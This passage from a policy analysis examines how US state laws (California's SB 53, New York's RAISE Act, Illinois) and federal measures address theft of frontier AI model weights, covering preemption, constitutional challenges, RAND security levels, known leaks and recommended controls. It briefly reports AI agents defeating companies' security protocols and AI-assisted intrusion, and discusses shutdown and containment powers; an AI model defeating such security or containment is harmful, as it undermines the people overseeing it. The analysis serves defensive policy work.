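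Developer A, which promised hardware-isolated storage and never built it, could face much more severe penalties under a federal contract than under SB 53. If A had made that promise in a federal contract and then knowingly billed the agency as if it had kept the promise, the government could sue under the False Claims Act and recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties. An agency could also refuse to hire developer B until it improved its access controls, a power that none of the state laws gives an attorney general.

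### Criminal law

Two federal criminal laws apply to a person who steals model weights, but neither requires the developer to prevent the theft. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, with a maximum of 15 years in prison if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government.

The trade-secret law gives developers a reason to take precautions, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. If a company left its weights on an open server, prosecutors might be unable to charge the thief under that law. But the standard is low, since courts ask what is reasonable for protecting a business secret. Measures adequate against a dishonest competitor may be useless against an intelligence service, and the test does not depend on how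 many people a stolen model could help to kill.

Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize some computer-crime cases in which the criminal uses AI. The priority would cover someone who used AI agents to break into a developer's network, but not an employee who walked out with the weights on a hard drive, although prosecutors could still charge the employee with theft.

### State and federal approaches compared

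| | State laws | October 2023 order (rescinded) | January 2025 export rule (repealed) | Federal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Large frontier developers | Companies developing or planning dual-use foundation models | Exporters of certain closed weights and approved data center operators | Only companies that accept a contract or agreement |
| Trigger | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Dangerous abilities, with computing thresholds as an interim test | Export of the weights, or approval to receive chips | Signing the contract or agreement |
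| Security standard | The developer's own framework | None, only a description of protections | Baseline obligations for approved operators | Whatever the contract or agreement specifies |
| Who checks | State attorneys general, plus a private auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Commerce, from company reports | Commerce | The agency that made the contract or agreement |
| Consequence of failure | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation | Penalties for not reporting, none for weak security | Export penalties, which Commerce chose not to enforce | Loss of the contract, or a lawsuit over false claims |

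Of the measures in the table, only the state laws now require private developers to address weight security without their agreement. California's requirement is already in force, and a company can't avoid it by declining to work with the government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. If those challenges succeeded against these three laws, no general federal duty would replace them.

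Federal contracts probably contain the strictest terms, since they can specify particular defenses and let the government inspect them. But they cover only what the government buys, so they might not apply to a model that its developer judged too dangerous to sell. The 2023 order would have covered such a model from the planning stage, but it required companies only to provide information. No federal law has ever let the government both learn how each dangerous model is protected and require better protection.

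Three proposals in Congress could change that, though none had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it presumably wouldn't set a minimum standard for weight security. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The regulator could consider weight security when deciding, but a review at release would come too late if the model had already been stolen. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe how a company stored its weights if their job included security. It would also make developers liable for their models'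 unintended actions against others. A poisoner's deliberate use of a stolen model doesn't fit that description well, so the rule might add little pressure to prevent theft.

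## Can these state laws survive federal preemption and constitutional challenge?

The three laws will probably survive unless Congress overrides them, at least as far as they concern the security of weights. Congress could do so with a single statute but had not passed one by early December 2026. The Trump administration has attacked state AI laws with lawsuits, agency statements and threats to withhold money.

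### What an executive order can do to a state law

Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. A federal statute can state that it preempts state laws on a subject. It can also preempt them by implication if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. A federal agency's regulations can have the same effect, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to write them.

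An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it can't cancel a state statute by itself. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not oblige Texas courts to reconsider a death sentence, even though the president was trying to carry out a treaty obligation. Executive Order 14365 doesn't claim to preempt anything, as Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the legal research institute LawAI.

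President Trump signed that order on 11 December 2025. The text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It gives federal officials several tasks:

- The Attorney General must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
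- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
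- Agencies must look for grants they can withhold from states with disfavored laws.
- White House advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress.

A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The signed order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought this change made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53.

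### The campaign so far

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026. The Department of Justice's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's legal grounds and doesn't name any state law.

In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The federal complaint alleged that Colorado's law compelled discrimination by race and sex in violation of the Equal Protection Clause (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). That theory does not obviously apply to a rule about storing model weights. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court ruled.

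Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which reviewed the federal campaign on 29 November, mentions no lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The Commerce Department's list, due on 11 March, could have served as a formal threat against these laws. But the department had not published it when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared in May. The FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication.

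The FCC would have trouble writing a valid standard, because Congress gave it power over telecommunications services and AI isn't one. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility". If the FCC succeeded, its standard would cover reporting and disclosure, so it could replace the states' rules on publishing frameworks without affecting developers' duty to follow their own security practices.

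The FTC's preemption theory is even less relevant to weight security, because a duty to secure weights doesn't require a model to alter its outputs. In July 2026, the commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

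The threat to grants may have more effect, since a state could lose money for years while it fought in court. Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion in broadband money is at risk nationwide. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the government could not condition transport grants on cooperation with immigration enforcement, which helps the states' case. But the broadband statute makes the agency's decisions harder to challenge. California and New York can probably afford to lose the money. California's law would keep large developers writing about weight security even if Illinois gave in, because they can use one framework in every state.

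State officials have shown little sign of backing down. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the order "outrageous", and New York's attorney general created an enforcement unit in November, as EconoTimes reported. Some supporters of the order may not object much to these laws. The America First Policy Institute, which backs the order, wants a federal framework to distinguish child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

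### Preemption bills in Congress

A June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, posed the greatest threat to the state laws. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have created a federal requirement for large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The ban would probably have suspended the weight-security provisions in all three states.

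The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. That list doesn't include weight security. A developer could argue that weight security is part of risk transparency because the duty appears in a published framework. California could answer that following a security practice is different from publishing it. Illinois's audit is clearly among the listed subjects, though the word "new" might protect existing laws.

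In November, Trahan published a revised plan for "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in force if they are more protective than the federal one. A Broadband Breakfast article raised the question of who would decide which law is more protective. That should be easy to decide for weight security if the federal act sets no requirement, because any duty protects the public more than none. Transformer reported in December that neither Trahan's bill nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a broader ban on state AI laws less likely.

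### Do the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily?

Without a federal statute preempting these laws, opponents have to rely on the Constitution. Commerce and national security arguments could defeat a duty to secure weights, but a free speech argument applies only to the duty to publish.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, set out the commerce argument for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. It has four premises:

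1. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress has done nothing. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.
2. Under Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), a law that treats local and outside companies alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.
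3. State AI laws impose large costs elsewhere, because a developer can't write a safety plan for one state only.
4. The local benefits are small, because paperwork doesn't make a model safer.

National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023) made the second premise much harder to use. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, at an expected cost of about $300 million, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, stressing that the dormant Commerce Clause mainly concerns states that favor their own businesses. Producers could change all their farms, keep separate pigs for California, or stop selling there. The argument can still be made, because six justices wanted to keep the Pike test and four thought the producers' claims of a substantial burden should go forward.

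The frontier AI laws don't favor local companies. Several of the biggest developers have their headquarters in California, so SB 53 burdens the state's own industry heavily. Jed Stiglitz of Cornell told Axios in *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that the core of the argument against such laws requires discrimination against other states. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, a conservative commentary in The Daily Signal, notes that state AI laws treat in-state and out-of-state companies equally. Ropes & Gray, a corporate law firm, also expects the administration's theories to face significant obstacles in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026).

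The third premise is largely true of weights. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* responds that online companies can now adapt their services to each state. It relies on Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites. That argument works for a chatbot feature, which a developer can switch off in Texas, but not for a model's weights, which a developer can't secure for Californians alone. Ross is a better answer because the Court upheld California's ban even though some producers might have to change their farms nationwide.

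The burden is also light. A developer chooses its own security practices, and only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need a framework. Perault and Ramaswamy were writing about a California bill on automated decisions, Colorado's old law and New York's RAISE Act as first passed. They worried most about startups without lawyers and about open-source developers who might be unable to release a model. The rewritten RAISE Act no longer bans risky deployment, and its revenue test exempts small companies from the framework requirement.

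The fourth premise is awkward for defenders of SB 53 because even some advocates of regulation think the law does little. Bullock replies that weighing a safety law's benefits is a job for legislatures and that judges are unlikely to take it over. The law that failed in Pike required Arizona cantaloupes to be packed in Arizona, and the Court expressly said it was not dealing with safety legislation.

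Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that a state may not control business that happens wholly outside its borders. In 2025, a federal appeals court relied on that rule to uphold an order blocking Minnesota's ban on excessive price increases for generic drugs. The objection applies better to unreleased weights than to products. The RAISE Act's territorial limit would probably exclude a model that a company trains and stores in Texas and does not offer to anyone. SB 53 has no such limit, so a company with no business in California could ask a court for an exemption. A company that manages the model from San Francisco would have a much weaker claim.

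### Does required publication violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but stricter when it requires them to give an opinion on a controversial subject. Opponents can argue that the framework California makes companies publish is such an opinion, because experts disagree about when a model poses a catastrophic risk. They can also argue that the state could protect the public without requiring companies to publish one.

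Perault and Ramaswamy cite recent decisions in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against social media disclosure laws. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against a law that required platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism.

The closest AI case has gone better for the state. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI sued over it in December 2025. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, an explainer from an AI policy research group, the trial court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the parties were still filing briefs in July 2026. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups supported the state, according to the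 Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

A win for California there wouldn't settle the matter for SB 53, because a list of datasets is more plainly factual than a judgment about catastrophic risk. But the security section of a framework is one of the easier parts to defend. Unlike a threshold for dangerous capability, which involves opinion, a statement that two employees must approve every copy of the weights is a fact about the company's own conduct. The company may also redact that statement if publishing it would help a thief.

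Even if developers completely won a First Amendment challenge, they would still have a security duty, because the Amendment doesn't protect a company's choice to leave its servers unsecured. SB 53 puts the duties to follow a framework and to publish it in the same sentence. However, the texts from the State of California and the New York State Senate both require courts to keep the valid parts of the law if another part fails. The attorneys general could then enforce an unpublished framework, once they found out what it promised. A developer could object that the legislatures wouldn't have wanted the rest of the law without publication, because both wrote that they intended "to create more transparency".

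### Does protection from foreign powers belong to the federal government?

Executive Order 14365 describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. The order doesn't use that claim against state rules on weight security, but a challenger could. They might argue that the weights of the best models are national-security assets, and that protecting them means defending them from foreign intelligence services. On this argument, states should leave that job to the federal government because the Constitution gives it responsibility for defense and foreign relations.

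The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted such arguments. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), it struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe during the Nazi era, because the law interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. In Zschernig v. Miller (1968), the Court struck down an Oregon inheritance rule even without such an agreement, because the rule led state judges to criticize communist governments.

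The argument is wrong to treat protecting weights as foreign policy. SB 53 covers theft by anyone and doesn't require California officials to judge or negotiate with another country. States already require companies to guard against hackers, some of whom work for foreign governments. For about two decades, California has required businesses that hold certain personal data to use reasonable security, and that law still applies when the hacker is a foreign spy. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text would have been slightly more vulnerable to this argument because they required developers to consider sophisticated attackers, but neither singled out a foreign country.

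The security duty also doesn't contradict any federal policy. The administration's AI Action Plan recommends better protection against theft, and its order on frontier models leaves developers' security to them. If the president reached an agreement with another government on securing frontier models, a state rule that interfered with it would be much more vulnerable to preemption. A state's legal power to regulate the companies that foreign spies target doesn't depend on its ability to stop the spies.

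### How the laws make room for federal rules

SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Constitution would produce that result anyway, but the clause encourages a court to remove only the conflicting part. California also protects the law at the local level by barring cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

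SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, which presumably means that a developer can't obey both. Suppose a developer's framework requires two of its own engineers to approve every transfer of weights, but a defense contract lets only federal officials approve transfers from a classified site. The contract would prevail at that site. If the contract instead set weaker security than the framework, the developer could satisfy both by following the framework. The rewritten RAISE Act has no such exception, so a developer in New York with the same conflict would have to change its framework or argue that federal law preempts the framework's approval rule.

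California and New York also let their agencies accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own. A federal statute, regulation or guidance document can qualify if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses this route and then falls short of the federal standard violates the state act, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding under state law. New York also requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report.

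California and New York don't let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's requirement on weight security. California's option to follow federal rules covers only the section on incidents, and New York's covers only the subdivision that requires reports. Only Illinois's broader clause might extend to weight security. In California and New York, a developer can still follow one set of practices by writing a federal security standard into its framework.

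## Can a US state protect weights from theft by a foreign government?

A US state can't stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights, but it can require developers to take precautions that make theft harder and help them detect it sooner. Those precautions are still worth having against foreign governments, because the leading developers may not yet be fully secure even against organized criminals.

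### Attackers and security levels

The security of model weights is usually measured against the five levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level matches a class of attacker, defined by the people, time and money it can put into one operation. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. The study identified 38 distinct routes to the weights and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

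| Attacker | Rough upper limit for one operation | Security level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 1 |
| Professionals seeking easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 2 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 3 |
| Leading government hacking agencies, in ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | 4 |
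| The most capable of those agencies, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 5 |

The classes are points on a continuum, and the estimates are rough averages of opinions that sometimes differed widely. Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centers, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers.

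RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach security level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its early ideas included completely isolated networks, physical limits on how much data can leave a site, and hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nevo also warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, a defense that stops a criminal gang this year may not stop it next year.

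RAND assumes that developers usually need to keep a model available online, which limits how far they can isolate it. That limit largely disappears for a model the developer has decided not to offer. Such a model needs no connection to customers, so the developer can keep it on isolated machines with much less harm to its business. The model that would be most dangerous if stolen may therefore be one of the easier ones to secure.

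### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that RAND had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, since an outsider could miss a defense the company keeps secret.

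In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and foreign governments using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. SB 53 requires a company to follow the practices it describes, so a company can disclose all this and still comply.

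Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' defenses, told the newspaper that even level 3 is "well below what you need" against a country like China. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen said improvement would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. These measures could slow research. Mehta also notes that US officials had just revealed that both companies' software could break certain encryption standards. A foreign government therefore has reasons besides weapons to want these models, and it may give stealing them a higher priority than the weapons risk alone would justify.

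Some of the weaknesses seem to be within reach of attackers with far fewer than a thousand people and far less than a billion dollars. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used a commercial chatbot to break into OpenAI. Copying a company's weights should be harder than breaking in, because the weights should sit behind further defenses.

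### What thieves have taken so far

There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign government copying a frontier model's unreleased weights. But such a theft could have happened without becoming public, because skilled spies leave few traces, a victim may prefer not to disclose it, and the state laws don't require a report until a theft has hurt someone or done enormous damage.

Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irretrievably by 2024. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, after the company gave copies to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Meta and Mistral had both willingly shared copies, so better defenses on their own servers would not have prevented these leaks.

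In the clearest espionage case, the stolen information was about designs. A federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Over about a year, while working with companies in China, Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account. Such knowledge is harder to protect than weights. RAND points out in a July 2026 extension of its framework that a developer can keep weights in a few places, while insights about how to build a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A foreign government with enough chips could use stolen insights to train its own model, and the weight-security provisions in the state laws would not cover that theft.

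Distillation is the best-documented kind of copying. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation gives a foreign government a cheaper way to get some of a model's abilities, but it only works on models that people outside the developer can query. To get a model that only its developer can query, the government would have to steal the weights or build an equivalent.

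### What each level of government can contribute

Defending against foreign intelligence services takes more than good software. The table separates what a state could provide itself, what it could require developers to do by law, and what lies outside its power.

| Need | A state can supply | A state can require of a developer | A state cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Warnings based on incident reports and attacks on its own agencies | Monitoring and prompt reports of break-ins | Spy abroad or decide who sees classified warnings |
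| Vetting of staff | Criminal-record checks | Background checks and two-person approval for access | Grant federal security clearances or search intelligence files |
| Secure hardware and sites | Research money and local police | Isolated networks, guards and fewer copies of the weights | Provide military sites or inspect foreign chip factories |
| Counterintelligence | Detectives to investigate a theft | A program to detect disloyal insiders | Use federal surveillance powers against foreign agents |
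| Deterrence | Prosecution of thieves it can arrest | Very little | Impose sanctions, expel diplomats or retaliate |

States have some capacity of their own. In August 2026, California announced an AI cyber defense program in its Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026). The program will use AI to find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to incidents, and every state agency will get an AI cybersecurity officer. It is meant primarily to protect the state's own systems, but the people it trains could also learn to assess a developer's incident report.

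A state has limited means of vetting the people who handle model weights. Federal law lets states authorize FBI fingerprint checks for particular jobs, so California could require them for engineers with access to the weights. The checks would have to comply with the state's employment laws, which limit when employers may ask about criminal history. But spies usually have clean records, and only the federal government holds the foreign intelligence files that would expose them.

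Deterring a foreign government is even harder. A state can't extradite a hacker from abroad without federal help, and federal law shields foreign governments from most lawsuits. Missouri won a default judgment of about $24 billion against China in 2025 over the hoarding of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the money will be hard to collect. The threat of a similar judgment is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service from trying to steal a frontier model.

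A state has real power over the items in the third column of the table. Developers own the servers, hire the engineers and decide how many copies of the weights exist, and a state law can regulate all of those decisions.

### New York's rule for financial firms

New York has regulated private cybersecurity in this way since 2017. Its Department of Financial Services, which now also houses the RAISE Act's office, DIGIT, enforces a regulation known as 23 NYCRR 500 on the banks, insurers and other financial companies that it licenses. The department strengthened the rule in November 2023, and the last of the new requirements took effect two years later. Subject to some exceptions for small firms, a company must have:

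- multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password
- encryption of nonpublic information, or in some cases an approved substitute
- yearly attempts by testers to break in, and regular scans for known flaws
- access limited to what each person's job requires, with a review at least once a year
- a chief information security officer who reports to the board
- a plan for responding to incidents

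The company must report serious incidents to the department within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. Every year its highest-ranking executive and its security chief must sign either a certification that the company complied or an admission that it didn't. The largest companies also need independent audits.

Developer B, with its passwords, second login step and list of approved engineers, would meet perhaps two of these requirements. It would have to encrypt its weights and pay someone to attack its network, regardless of what it had promised in its published framework. Developer A would have to do the same, but the rule would not require it to build hardware-isolated storage.

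The department enforces the rule. The most instructive case began in 2020, when its examiners discovered that Residential Mortgage Services, a lender, had never reported a breach from the year before. The company settled for $1.5 million. OneMain, a consumer lender, paid $4.25 million in 2023 over failings that included poor control of passwords. In 2024, the insurers GEICO and Travelers agreed to pay New York a combined $11.3 million after hackers stole drivers' personal information. These sums are small for large companies, but they are comparable to or larger than the maximum fines for AI developers.

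It is much less clear that the rule has made anyone safer. The best test came in 2020, when Russian intelligence hackers compromised SolarWinds network software used by thousands of organizations. The department reported in April 2021 that nearly 100 companies it regulated had been exposed, and that most of them had acted within days of the public warning. But it had no comparison group of similar companies outside its rule, and federal agencies were urging everyone to act at the same time. The rule may have helped companies respond, but it didn't help detect the hackers, who went unnoticed for months until a private security company found them.

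Stronger evidence would come from comparing breaches at covered companies with breaches at similar companies elsewhere. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because a company that starts looking for intruders finds more of them. New York has at least shown that a state can require specific security controls, inspect for them and punish companies that lack them.

### Where the comparison fails

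The department has far more power over a bank than over an AI company. It licenses the bank, can send in examiners at any time, and could ultimately shut it down. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT receives a disclosure statement and some reports. Placing DIGIT inside the department doesn't make AI developers subject to the department's cybersecurity rule, which covers companies operating under the state's banking, insurance and financial services laws.

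Banks also have federal regulators and long-established channels for sharing warnings with each other, so New York's rule adds to an existing system. For AI developers, the state duties are the main ones. That makes a state rule more valuable, but it also means the state lacks partners who can tell it what foreign hackers are currently doing.

A bank can respond to a stolen card number by issuing a new one and refunding the customer, but a developer can't remedy the theft of model weights that way. Encryption is also less useful for weights, because they have to be decrypted on many machines at once while the model runs. Special chips can protect data during the calculation, but the financial rule doesn't require them.

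Finally, the rule's controls roughly match the lower half of RAND's scale. They hinder criminals and careless insiders, but a thousand specialists with a billion dollars would expect multi-factor authentication and prepare for it.

### A minimum standard

A state could still do a lot by writing a similar list for developers whose models cross a weapons threshold. It could start with RAND's cheaper recommendations, which include keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and cutting the number of people who can open them. Even these would take some effort. *Security*, a talk on data centers published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common.

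The law could require at least level 3 for any dangerous model, and at least level 4 for one that the developer isn't offering to anyone. Demanding level 5 now would be a mistake, because a standard that no developer can meet either bans frontier models by accident or goes unenforced.

Moving from level 3 to level 4 could matter even though a foreign government would still be able to break in. At level 3, an ordinary operation may be enough. At level 4, the government might have to make the theft a top priority. RAND's upper limit on what the attacker can spend rises from 100 people and $10 million to 1,000 people and $1 billion, though a particular theft could cost much less. Even the richest government can run only a few top-priority operations at once.

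A shared minimum security standard would also make it harder for a thief to turn to the least protected of several similar models. It wouldn't cover a foreign developer that does no business in the state, or a company that publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

The usual objection is that the standard will go out of date. New York took more than six years to make its first major revision of the financial rule, and AI-assisted attackers will change their methods sooner than that. A statute could set the goal and let an agency update the measures each year, which the *SL5 Standard* also treats as necessary. DIGIT probably lacks the authority to do this under the current RAISE Act, and Cal OES certainly lacks it, so both states would need new legislation.

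### Auditors and California's SB 813

A list of required controls would also make audits more useful. Illinois's auditor will be able to check only whether B kept its modest promises. An auditor with a list could report that B doesn't encrypt its weights.

California's newest audit law, SB 813, is gentler because it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. It passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. Developers that hire one benefit if somebody later sues over harm, because a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, as Moses explains. The state must publish its criteria for approving these organizations by 1 May 2027.

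That reward is unusually weak for preventing the theft of weights. To sue a developer after an attack, victims would have to discover and prove that a foreign laboratory had used a stolen model, then show that better security would have prevented the theft. A developer worried about lawsuits will sensibly spend its audit budget on checking whether its chatbots harm users, because lawsuits over that harm are much easier to bring.

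California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the verifiers' job as reviewing "AI models and systems for safety risks". That phrase could cover security if the criteria require verifiers to employ people who understand it. Otherwise, a verifier might review only the model's behavior. The criteria are therefore the easiest place for California to add weight security without another vote in the Legislature.

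### Reporting a theft before it hurts anyone

A reporting duty could change how companies handle breaches like the one at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system and taken details about its technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board but not the FBI, because they thought the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but the FBI is much better placed than a company's executives to judge who an intruder works for.

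A report wouldn't recover stolen weights, but it could let the authorities warn other developers about the intruder, since a foreign agency that has robbed one company is likely to try others. Federal officials could look for the thieves, and public health agencies would know that someone outside the developer's control had a model that could help grow a pathogen. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

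SB 53's injury condition stops that information from arriving in time. Dropping the condition for stolen weights would add little work for honest developers, since confirmed thefts should be rare. Suspected thefts are harder to write rules for. Developers often can't tell for weeks whether an intruder copied anything, so if they had to report only proven thefts, the reports would come too late. The law could require a short first report when the developer has good reason to suspect a theft, followed by a fuller one.

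State officials may already forward reports to the federal government. For a suspected theft of weights, the law should require them to do so within hours, over a secure channel, and should let federal officials ask for the report to stay secret while they investigate. Getting information from the federal government is harder. Some state officials hold federal clearances and can receive classified warnings, but no state can make the National Security Agency share them. The distillation advisory shows how useful such warnings can be. It names the companies involved, describes how they hide their identity and recommends countermeasures. A state would have struggled to gather that information from its own developers' reports.

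### California's November 2026 recommendations

Governor Newsom's September order asked for proposals to update California's AI safety laws. Its preamble refers to "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons" and to AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents its main recommendations:

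- The state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, with independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

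None of these headline recommendations mentions weight theft, but the first two could easily cover it. A state baseline could include the controls described above. Verification during training would begin before the model was finished, when a thief could already take useful weights. Wider incident reporting could include thefts that have not injured anyone.

The shutdown power, which has drawn the most attention, lets California order a company to switch off its own servers, but it would do nothing about a stolen copy in a foreign laboratory. If the state has limited political capital for emergencies, it should use a good share of it to prevent theft.

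Verifiers would pose the same security risk as auditors. California should therefore hold them to the same security standard as the companies they check, and have them test models on the developer's premises wherever possible.

The proposals are not yet a bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses points out that California laws usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. An urgency clause would let the bill take effect sooner, but needs two-thirds of the votes.

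### Should states leave this to Washington?

Rosen wants the federal government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help, and Nevo wants a national program. No state has any of these. One could also argue that states should stay out altogether, because a state rule takes up engineers' time with paperwork and fills state offices with security plans that foreign hackers would want. Worse, it may persuade the public that the problem has been dealt with. Three different sets of controls could also be worse than one good set if security teams spend their time reconciling them.

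The concern about state offices is serious, and it is a good reason for inspectors to read a security plan on the developer's premises instead of keeping copies. Conflicting rules are also a real concern, though New York and Illinois have so far closely followed California's wording on weights. Neither concern justifies having no state duty to protect weights while there is no federal one.

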